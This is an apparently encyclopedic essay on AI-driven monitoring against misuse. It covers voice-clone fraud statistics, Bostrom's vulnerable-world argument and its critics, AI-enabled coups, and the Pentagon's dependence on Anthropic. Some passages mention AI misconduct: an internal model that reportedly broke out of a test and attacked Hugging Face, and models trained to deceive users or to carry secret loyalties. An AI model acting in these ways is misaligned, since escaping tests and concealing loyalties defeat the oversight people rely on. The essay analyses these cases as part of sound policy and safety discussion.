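# Pervasive AI monitoring as a defense against AI misuse, and the risks of the monitoring itself

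## What AI monitoring against misuse is and what it is meant to stop

Pervasive AI monitoring is the automated inspection of most people's calls, messages, payments or use of AI systems, without prior suspicion. Interest in it has grown because AI makes fraud and computer attacks easier. One person with the right software can copy a stranger's voice or keep up thousands of conversations at once. Similar software can also check traffic on a scale human staff never could. Whoever runs it can see into other people's private affairs and often has some power to interrupt them, and much of the argument over monitoring is about that power.

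Fraud leaves evidence in victims' complaints and payment records. The clearest case is voice-clone fraud, which uses synthetic speech to imitate a particular person, usually based on a short recording.

### One scam, step by step

In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, lost $15,000 after a phone call in which she heard what she thought was her daughter sobbing. According to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), the caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man then came on the line, claiming to be the daughter's lawyer. In The Nightly's account, *Sharon Brightwell*, he asked for $23,000 in bail, gave very detailed instructions and warned her not to tell the bank.

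Two details are less certain than most retellings suggest. WFLA and The Independent reported that the call seemed to come from the daughter's own number, but in FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller said she was using a different phone because the authorities had confiscated hers. The evidence that the voice was cloned is mostly Brightwell's own certainty ("I know my daughter's cry"), and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the voice as "purportedly" cloned. Human impersonators ran the same scam on grandparents before voice-cloning software existed.

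A scam of this kind first needs a sample of the voice. The OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Scam Targets Florida Family* (2024) reports that fifteen seconds from a television appearance were enough to clone the voice of Jay Shooster, another Floridian, whose parents almost paid $30,000 in fake bail. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites a figure of ten seconds from the security company Group-IB. Few people can keep that much speech off the internet, so the earliest realistic point of intervention is the company whose program makes the clone. It can ask who the customer is, demand proof that the speaker consented, or refuse. INTERPOL also describes dark-web sellers who offer voice clones in ready-made "synthetic identity kits" and who are unlikely to make these checks.

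Next, the scammer places the call, and can make it display a number they have no right to use, which is called caller-ID spoofing. Phone companies can try to verify the number by signing calls digitally, and can label or block calls that fail. These checks don't help if the scammer uses another phone and makes an excuse for it, as in FOX 13's version, because the number isn't forged.

The scammers then stage an emergency. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, says in *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* that these scams usually involve urgency, secrecy, and often a fake lawyer, police officer or doctor. It advises people to hang up and call the relative on a number they know is right, or to ask something only the real person could answer. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a marketing professor's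 recommendation that every family agree on a safe word. These defenses are free and require no monitoring, but they depend on a parent thinking clearly just after hearing what sounds like her child crying, and the scam is designed to prevent that. A detector, a model that scores a recording or call as genuine or synthetic, or as scam or not scam, could run during the call and warn her.

The last step is the payment. The FTC notes that scammers favor wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift cards because victims struggle to get that money back. A bank can question the customer, delay the transfer or refuse it. The fake lawyer's warning suggests that the people who called Brightwell knew this.

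Once stolen money has been sent, the remaining hope is that a bank will freeze it before it moves on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a team that asks banks to do this. In 2025 the team took up 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. It froze about half of the money in cases where the victims were 60 or older. Those rates are respectable, but 3,900 cases is very few compared with the roughly one million complaints the center received.

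### How much money is involved

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

"Distress" scams, the FBI's term for staged family emergencies like the one in Brightwell's case, account for a little over $5 million of the AI-related losses, while investment scams account for $632 million. Investment scammers use AI to hold many conversations with prospective victims, or to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to endorse a scheme. Even a perfectly accurate detector of relatives' cloned voices on phone calls would have missed the scams that caused most of the losses.

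The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the count includes victims who wrongly suspected AI and misses those who never noticed it. The bureau compares the $632 million with overall investment-scam losses of more than $8 billion, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realize how far AI is involved. The gap alone cannot show this, because plenty of investment fraud may use no AI, though some undercount is very likely. The AI-related complaints that the FBI lists by type of crime total 13,496, which leaves about two in five without a listed type. Because the label is new, there are no figures from earlier years to compare with.

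Many victims report nothing, often out of shame. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tries to correct for this. It estimates that true US losses in 2025 were over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, with $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The $6.3 billion is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor, so it looks like a scaled-up version of the FBI's count and would have the same faults.

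INTERPOL, the international police organization, cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that fraud of all kinds, with or without AI, caused worldwide losses of $442 billion in 2025. INTERPOL (2026) also stated in its press release that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. INTERPOL's assessment bases that claim on a report about cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, a company that analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, so it is poor evidence about scam calls to parents.

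INTERPOL's forecast draws on a survey of its member countries, which expect fraud to rise significantly over the next three to five years. INTERPOL argues that AI has already made traditional detection and public warnings largely ineffective, and calls for "adaptive, AI-driven defence mechanisms". The FTC, by contrast, still recommends a phone call to a known number. Neither organization reports how often its preferred defense works against a cloned voice.

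### Where monitoring can sit

Where an AI-driven defense runs determines what data it can use and what its operator can do to people.

| Place | Data available there | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's phone | Sound of the call, messages, contacts | Warn the user, or silence or end the call |
| Phone company | Numbers, times, durations and routes of calls; the sound too, if law and equipment allow | Label or block calls, trace them, report them |
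| Bank or payment service | Payer, payee, amount, account history | Warn, delay, refuse, freeze, report |
| AI company | Account details, requests, uploaded recordings, the system's output | Refuse a request, suspend the user, report |
| State | Complaints, police records, and whatever the law lets it demand from the others | Warn victims, seek freezes, prosecute, impose duties on the others |

A warning on the phone is the mildest of these. With on-device processing, the user's phone analyzes the content without sending it to a server, and the user can ignore the warning. A phone company can notice one number dialing thousands of strangers, which a single handset could not detect. Banks handle the payment, a step that nearly every scam shares, and can flag a suspicious payment whether the voice was human or synthetic. But a bank's powers are also harsher, because a customer cannot override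 an account freeze.

AI companies can sometimes step in before there is a victim, but they can't see a scammer who runs a downloaded model on a private computer or buys a clone from one of the dark-web vendors INTERPOL describes. The state seldom monitors calls itself. Its particular strength is combining records from everyone else.

Operators also differ in what they inspect. Content is what people say, write or upload, such as the sound of a call or the text of a request to an AI system. Metadata is the record around it, such as who called whom and for how long, or which account paid which. Identity verification establishes who a customer is, or whether a caller has the right to a number, without requiring anyone to follow what the customer then does. One example is a know-your-customer rule, which requires a company to identify its customers before serving them. Identity verification is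 limited because a person with a verified name can still lie.

Metadata can be very useful on its own. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon lost more than $6 million to business email compromise, in which fraudsters impersonate a trusted contact by email and redirect a payment. The FBI's freezing team found in its files that the receiving account had been involved in another fraud the month before. The receiving bank, which had already frozen the account, alerted the city's bank, which recalled the wire. The team matched the two cases by account number, so no one had to scan the city's correspondence.

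Using data against fraud is not pervasive monitoring when the search starts from reports of crime rather than from everyone. In Operation Level Up, another FBI program, agents use complaint data to find and warn people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams. They notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, and the FBI estimates the savings at $226 million.

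### Counting a detector's mistakes

A system that inspects everybody will make mistakes about people who have done nothing, and four terms describe how many. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 calls, of which 100 are fraudulent. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent calls | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

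The 45 genuine calls that set off an alarm are false positives, or false alarms. The false-positive rate is their share of all genuine calls (45 out of 900, or 5%). The 10 fraudulent calls that set off no alarm are false negatives, or misses. The false-negative rate is their share of all fraudulent calls (10 out of 100, or 10%). The base rate is the share of all inspected cases that are fraudulent (100 out of 1,000, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (90 out of 135, or about 67%).

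If 10% of calls are scams, a detector that catches nine scams in ten and wrongly flags one genuine call in twenty is wrong in a third of its alarms. Fraud is far rarer than that among ordinary phone calls, so the same detector would be wrong in a larger share of its alarms.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people. Where to set it depends on what happens after an alarm. A warning on a screen wastes a few seconds, while a blocked payment can leave someone unable to pay rent.

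Whether a result counts as a false alarm or a miss also depends on what the detector is meant to find. A model that detects synthetic speech is correct if it flags a patient who speaks through a voice synthesizer and passes a con artist using his own voice. If the same model is used to detect scams, the first result is a false alarm and the second is a miss.

### Beyond fraud

The same issues arise with cyberattacks and with weapons, especially biological ones, where AI companies in particular might watch for users who seek help with an attack. A single successful attack could do more harm than years of phone fraud, and there is much less data. In 2025 the FBI's AI label appeared on 16 complaints about ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's systems until the victim pays, and their reported losses came to zero. The bureau cautions that its ransomware totals normally leave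 out lost business, repairs and wages, and that some victims report no loss figure. For weapons, there are no such complaints to count. A bank can check its detector against thousands of confirmed frauds a year, but someone who screens for bioweapon attempts may never see a confirmed case, and so can't measure the base rate or the share of attempts missed.

An AI monitoring system that can score every call, hold any payment or close any account would work just as well against a journalist's sources or an opposition party's donors as against a scammer who poses as a lawyer and asks for bail money. Almost any amount of monitoring can seem justified when the harm it is meant to prevent is large enough, which leaves open the question of when the monitoring becomes more dangerous than the misuse.

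## The case for pervasive monitoring

The best-known argument for monitoring everyone comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

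Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks the world escaped the easy-nukes situation by luck, because nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

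Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. The paper defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

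Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and surveillance does not help equally with all of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, this is the main case for it |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain from using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Unclear, and it might make wars worse |
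| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Usually unnecessary, because penalties can come afterwards |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | Little, because nobody means any harm |

He finds other remedies for the first type too weak to rely on. Other scientists would rediscover anything kept secret, and the ingredients may already be too widespread to restrict. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He therefore turns to "preventive policing" good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. If a single pathogen release could kill billions, every country would need such policing, so he adds global governance to make reluctant states comply.

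### The high-tech panopticon

To show how far monitoring could go, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP, at $140 per person a year. He says in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

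His stated conclusions are more limited than the proposal many readers have taken this to be. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid, and he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. For the near term he suggests narrower steps, such as know-your-customer rules for biotech suppliers and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

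In his least cautious passage, he considers building a sophisticated monitoring system early and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that building the system carefully before a crisis might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

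### Four premises and some arithmetic

Without the urn, the argument goes like this:

1. The ability to cause mass destruction becomes cheap, so a great many people have it.
2. A few of them will use it, whatever the punishment.
3. Defenses cannot absorb every attack, and even a small number of successes would be catastrophic.
4. Someone therefore has to detect attackers while they are still preparing, which means watching everyone who has the ability.

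Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If N people have the ability and each has an independent probability p of being willing to use it, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, the results are as follows.

| People with the ability | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
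| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Reducing the number of willing people helps surprisingly little once the ability is widespread. If p halves in the last row, the chance is still 99.3%. Bostrom reaches a similar result with a different argument. He does not know how many attackers a catastrophe would take, and treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual changes it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so he estimates this would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

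The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and he offers no data for it. The rate may also differ between people with advanced biology training and the general population. But if a technology became easy enough for all eight billion people to use, even a rate of one in 100 million would mean 80 willing attackers.

The same arithmetic means the monitoring must be very reliable. Against ten attackers, a system that stops each one with 99% reliability still lets at least one through about 10% of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes 99.9% reliability. False alarms must also be rare. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that ratio requires a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000.

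Once many people have the ability, it is hard to deny the second premise, that somebody will attack. But that alone does not justify pervasive monitoring. Burglary is certain too, and few people conclude that the police should have a camera in every home. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that defenses cannot absorb the attacks. Bostrom largely stipulates this by defining a Type 1 technology as one that makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it is now. If such a technology appears, the case for intense monitoring is strong, but he has not shown that one will.

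### Whether defense can keep up

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, disputes the third premise. He argues that surveillance is unnecessary because dangerous technologies usually have "antidotes". For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered virus. He also doubts that surveillance is sufficient, because a state that can watch everyone might not use that ability to stop pandemics. He concludes that faster progress is safer, since it brings the antidotes sooner.

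Commenters on Tabarrok's essay raised two objections. One was that he had changed the subject, because if masks and vaccines are enough, the virus was never a black ball. The other was that an antidote has to be distributed as well as invented. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while the protection may have to work everywhere, all the time. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative costs, so that a virus costing $5 per infection might need a vaccine at $1 a dose. Comparing costs is more useful than asking whether an antidote exists, but it leaves out time, since even a cheap vaccine does little good if it arrives after the infections.

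The evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage varies by field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls AI "often offense dominant", meaning that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Its best example is biology, where a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still working on a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, citing one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

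The claim is less certain for computer attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an attacker of critical infrastructure needs to find only one overlooked flaw, while the defender has to patch them all. But *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "balance" can refer to the damage done, the difficulty of attacking or the likelihood of war. It concludes that asking which side is ahead is less useful than asking how AI will shift the balance. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall picture "unclear and often contentious".

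This uncertainty does not refute Bostrom's argument, which requires only one technology that defenders cannot handle. Engineered pathogens are the most plausible candidate. But the uncertainty does make the general claim that AI favors attackers too weak to justify monitoring everything people do with AI.

### Versions of the argument about AI

AI could make the first premise true by giving many people skills that only a few experts have now. Training an AI system of a given ability gets cheaper as algorithms improve, so each year more people could build a dangerous one, and preventing this requires watching more people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a future with little regulation and concludes that Cold War deterrence would not apply there. Defenders would have to counter each offensive technology in turn, which "may be hopeless" if some are much easier to use as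 weapons than to defend against. The paper then raises surveillance as a possible way to prevent harm while leaving advanced AI widely available.

This reasoning ultimately implies that centralization is unavoidable. Some authority, most likely the US and Chinese governments, would have to obtain the most powerful systems first and stop anyone else from building unmonitored ones. Ordinary people could still use AI, but only versions that the authority had checked. A medical research system, for example, would invent drugs but refuse to design pathogens. One defense of this arrangement is that AI would create so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers could keep everybody comfortable. This is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on the rulers' goodwill, and people who cannot remove their government have no remedy if that goodwill ends. The monopoly would also give very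 few people the means to carry out an AI-enabled coup.

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), thinks the United States is already moving in this direction. He points to an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to government pressure on companies to delay or restrict releases. He expects freely downloadable models that run on home computers to eventually have today's most dangerous abilities, and doubts any government will tolerate that. He also argues that central control could last because a government with the best AI can use it to monitor chips and watch for rivals who are catching up, whereas the printing press gave rulers no way to stop others from printing.

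Leicht dislikes this prospect and wants to divide the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. Yet he concedes that the case for treating AI as a security matter is "too good on the substance" to oppose directly. He has better evidence that the danger exists than that it will spread, because the incidents he describes involved the leading companies' own models, and the danger from models run on home computers is still a forecast.

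In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People would have to stop caring about privacy, line their homes and underwear with lead, or accept an "x-ray Leviathan", a state that inspects everybody's glasses. He says the comparison to AI is "barely a metaphor", because AI extracts information from signals that used to reveal nothing, such as a person's walk or the sound of typing.

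Hammond expects dangerous misuse to be rare, but thinks a rare threat can still lead to rules for everyone. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. If AI creates security risks everywhere, more and more places may come to work like airports, where people accept searches as a condition of entry. He predicts this shift but doesn't welcome it. He sees liberal democracy as balanced between an AI Leviathan and the collapse of the state, and thinks speeding up defensive AI may be the best hope of avoiding the Leviathan. He also thinks the United States overreacted to the attacks of September 11, 2001. His argument doesn't require a weapon that can end civilization. Frequent smaller threats would be enough, so his argument applies better to phone scams than Bostrom's does.

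The most practical argument is that people will need AI to protect them from AI. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) want the United States and its allies to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. They expect the countermeasures to involve advanced AI too, much as vaccine researchers have to work with dangerous pathogens. Some of this work may need data that only governments hold, including law enforcement records. INTERPOL similarly calls for AI-driven defenses against fraud.

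Defenders will probably need AI, but this does not mean that AI has to monitor everyone. AI can also help defend against misuse by repairing software or designing vaccines, without observing anyone. Monitoring needs its own justification, particularly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, AI that helps governments analyze vast streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control.

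### Objections to the remedy

Some of Bostrom's critics accept that the danger may be real but doubt his proposed solution. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would rather map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the black balls. He also worries that surveillance would produce more attackers, because heavier policing would radicalize more people, and their attacks would seem to justify still heavier policing. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death.

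A fictional astrophysicist is weak evidence for this effect, and Ćirković doesn't estimate its size. The arithmetic above suggests that the effect would matter most while few people have the ability to attack. If 10,000 people have it, doubling the share who are willing raises the chance that at least one is willing from 1% to 2%. If ten million have it, someone would almost certainly attack anyway, and the additional attackers would mainly make the monitors' task harder.

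In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign yet of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" can lead. They argue that whoever claims to protect "humanity" also gets to decide what humanity needs, and that a "global security elite" could pass off its own interests as everyone's. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use "response risk" for the related danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good.

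Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures increase a society's totalitarian potential only in proportion to the threat. Several commenters on Tabarrok's essay likewise complained that he had turned an analysis into a recommendation. Bostrom's paper has passages that support each reading. Its conclusion leaves the overall judgment open, but the policy summary on its first page says that a general defense against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Ćirković's reply also does not settle who measures the threat, and proportionality restrains the people who run the surveillance very little if they make that measurement themselves.

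Commentators also disagree about whether the monitoring could be temporary. One commenter suggested that unusually strong surveillance of particular activities might make sense during an unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that this works only with a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom does not provide one. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a forum essay that goes through the argument premise by premise, opposes worldwide surveillance partly because a totalitarian government might become permanent, which would itself be a catastrophe of the kind the surveillance was meant to prevent.

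### Why fraud is different

Voice-clone scams easily meet the first premise, since the software is cheap and needs only seconds of speech. They meet the second even more easily, because fraud is profitable and far more than one person in a million is willing to try it. The third premise fails because, although a scam can ruin an elderly victim for good, society can recover by compensating victims, freezing accounts and changing its rules after each loss.

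Bostrom notes that even the September 11 attacks were "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. INTERPOL cites an estimate of $442 billion in worldwide fraud losses, which is less than half of 1% of world economic output. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a fall in output more than a hundred times as large, lasting over ten years.

Fraud is closest to his Type 2b, in which many people profit from acts that each do limited harm. He says closer surveillance is usually unnecessary for this type, because the authorities can hold offenders accountable afterwards and tolerate "a few" who escape. He allows for exceptions where the harmful behavior is very hard to observe. Scammers hide well, often in other countries, but their victims can report them and the payments leave records, as in the Oregon case.

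Scammers also respond to incentives, unlike the apocalyptic residual. If a payment delay makes a scheme less profitable, some will give up. Because fraud happens constantly, a bank can try a measure on some customers, count the losses and false alarms, and then extend or drop it. Nobody can run that experiment with city-destroying attacks. The argument for building the whole system in advance is therefore much weaker for fraud.

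To be justified against fraud, then, monitoring has to save more than it costs. At Bostrom's hypothetical $140 per person, a panopticon for about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $48 billion a year. That is more than twice all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and over fifty times those labeled as AI-related. If the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148 billion in true losses is right, the system would pay for itself by preventing about a third of them, before counting the harm to privacy or to people wrongly accused. Software that screens calls should cost far less than a camera around everyone's neck, so a narrower system might easily be worth its price. But its supporters have to show this with figures for losses prevented and false alarms, because the argument from a weapon that could kill a billion people does not apply to fraud.

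Bostrom writes that an invention might make criminal enterprises so much more scalable or damaging that only unprecedented surveillance could contain them, which would bring fraud closer to his main argument. This is not far-fetched, since AI lets scammers run many more conversations at once, but the losses measured so far are nowhere near that level. His main argument applies much better when an AI company checks whether a user wants help making a pathogen, because a single miss could be disastrous and the company can check without listening to anyone's phone calls.

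## The case that monitoring creates the greater danger

Monitoring is expensive, reduces privacy, and leads to false accusations. Its critics say the greater danger is that the people who run it could use it to take or keep political power.

Watching a whole population used to require an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and perhaps twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, and it still didn't hear most conversations. If Americans talk to one another by phone for an average of ten minutes a day, listening to all 1.7 billion minutes of daily conversation in eight-hour shifts would take about 3.5 million people, more than twice the number of active-duty US troops. Software can transcribe and classify the same calls with almost no staff.

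Staff can also refuse orders, work slowly, warn the target or talk to a reporter. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power" in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. An AI system could refuse too, if its developers trained it to. But a ruler who controls the training, or can buy a more obedient system elsewhere, can remove that check without having to persuade anyone.

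### From records to control

The first step in monitoring a hypothetical volunteer who raises money for an opposition party would be collecting data about her, which has mostly happened already. Her phone company knows whom she calls, her bank knows who donates, and data brokers sell her phone's location history. An interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) says that surveillance used to be limited by how much data could be collected and is now limited by how much can be analyzed.

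In the second step, identification, software links the phone, the account and the movements to one named person. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these "individually innocuous" pieces into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

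The third step is prediction, where a model scores how likely she is to organize a protest. The model doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful to a ruler who wants to frighten people. Suppose a city of one million has 1,000 organizers, and the model flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. That is 900 organizers and 49,950 other people, so fewer than one in fifty of those flagged is an organizer. The ruler can tolerate this error rate because the people wrongly flagged will be frightened too.

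Selective enforcement is another danger. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labor would let a leader use them against opponents. If software can check every tax return and permit the volunteer has ever filed, it will probably find a mistake. The charge may be accurate, but it is still an abuse to investigate her and ignore her neighbors, and a judge who sees only her case may have no way to notice it.

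The last step is deterrence. Other donors hear about the tax case and stop giving. The system can then deter people even when nobody is looking at the data, as long as they believe somebody might be.

Anti-fraud systems already carry out the first three steps for a different purpose, and a bank that can freeze an account can carry out a form of the fourth. That is one reason China's police-run anti-fraud app attracts suspicion. The later steps still require someone willing to misuse the system, and many countries have laws and institutions meant to stop that.

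### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what happens if those institutions themselves depend on AI. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they identify three risk factors. The last column below shows how each one applies to monitoring.

| Risk factor | How it helps a coup | Possible effect on a monitoring system |
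|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys one person | It investigates anyone the leader names, and no analyst can object |
| Secret loyalties | AI appears to serve an institution but works for someone else | It ignores the plotters, or passes them their opponents' data |
| Exclusive access | A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else | Only they can search the combined records, or hack into them |

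These factors can reinforce one another. The head of an AI company could replace the staff with obedient AI and order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, eventually including systems that the army buys. Developers can already train models to deceive users, but in April 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover.

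Surveillance is secondary in this account. Most of the report's scenarios involve military robots, because soldiers in mature democracies have rarely backed coups and robots might. Surveillance matters more in backsliding, a slower route in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one by one. In one scenario, a head of state takes personal control of the country's best AI and uses it to win elections, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature.

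The scenario is fictional and shows only that the steps fit together. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but these are limited evidence because they happened without AI and seldom in established democracies. Forethought also says that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed at the time of writing. But selective enforcement needs only software that reads tax returns and phone records well enough for a human prosecutor to follow up, so backsliding is the more immediate danger.

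The authors propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Rules.** AI should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Government AI should not serve partisan interests, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- **Technical enforcement.** Developers should test whether models keep to these rules, give outside auditors access to the models and their training data, and maintain security that even senior executives cannot bypass.
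- **More people with power.** Companies should disclose what their models can do and share the strongest ones with several independent parties. Governments should buy from more than one supplier and avoid a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

Some of these remedies are themselves monitoring. Companies would log how people use powerful models and review the logs for signs of a plot, taking into account each user's role and duties. Because this monitoring is aimed at a small number of executives and officials, it needs far less data about the public than a system that scores everyone's phone calls, though someone still has to watch the reviewers.

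A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might also be strong enough to cancel the safeguards. The paper accepts this but argues that some safeguards are hard for a leader to cancel alone. One of its examples is that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for AI that it buys.

### Depending on one company

A company that supplies the defenses could also become too powerful. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra expects that defenders will need their own AI, as Zelikow and colleagues do, but she worries about who will supply it. Relying on AI for defense is manageable while several companies sell roughly equal systems. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow so large that only the leading company's own AI could defend against that company's AI.

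The police and the army would then depend on a single supplier. Cotra argues that if its systems obeyed its chief executive ahead of the law, the government would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best model and use it to develop weapons.

She doubts that anyone can keep several companies exactly level, and a closer race would leave each of them less time for safety work. She favors two other rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify that companies follow both rules. The drawback of the first rule is that attackers could buy the models too.

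The US military has already experienced a milder version of this dependence. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorized for its classified work. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic asked Palantir, a military data contractor, whether Claude had been used in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic has called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a warning that the software might refuse to work in the next operation. He said the leadership then realized how dependent it was on one provider "without another alternative".

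Michael responded by bringing in OpenAI and xAI and seeking approval for Google, much as Forethought would recommend. By September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the switch was nearly complete. Because the department could replace Anthropic within a year, it did not have to accept the company's terms. Cotra's argument is about a future in which no rival comes close to the leading supplier, and this episode provides little evidence about how likely that future is.

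### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same months tested whether a supplier's terms could restrain a government. Anthropic had always barred the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this limit as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the government version only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The company could therefore monitor ordinary customers much more closely than the customer with the greatest power to abuse the product.

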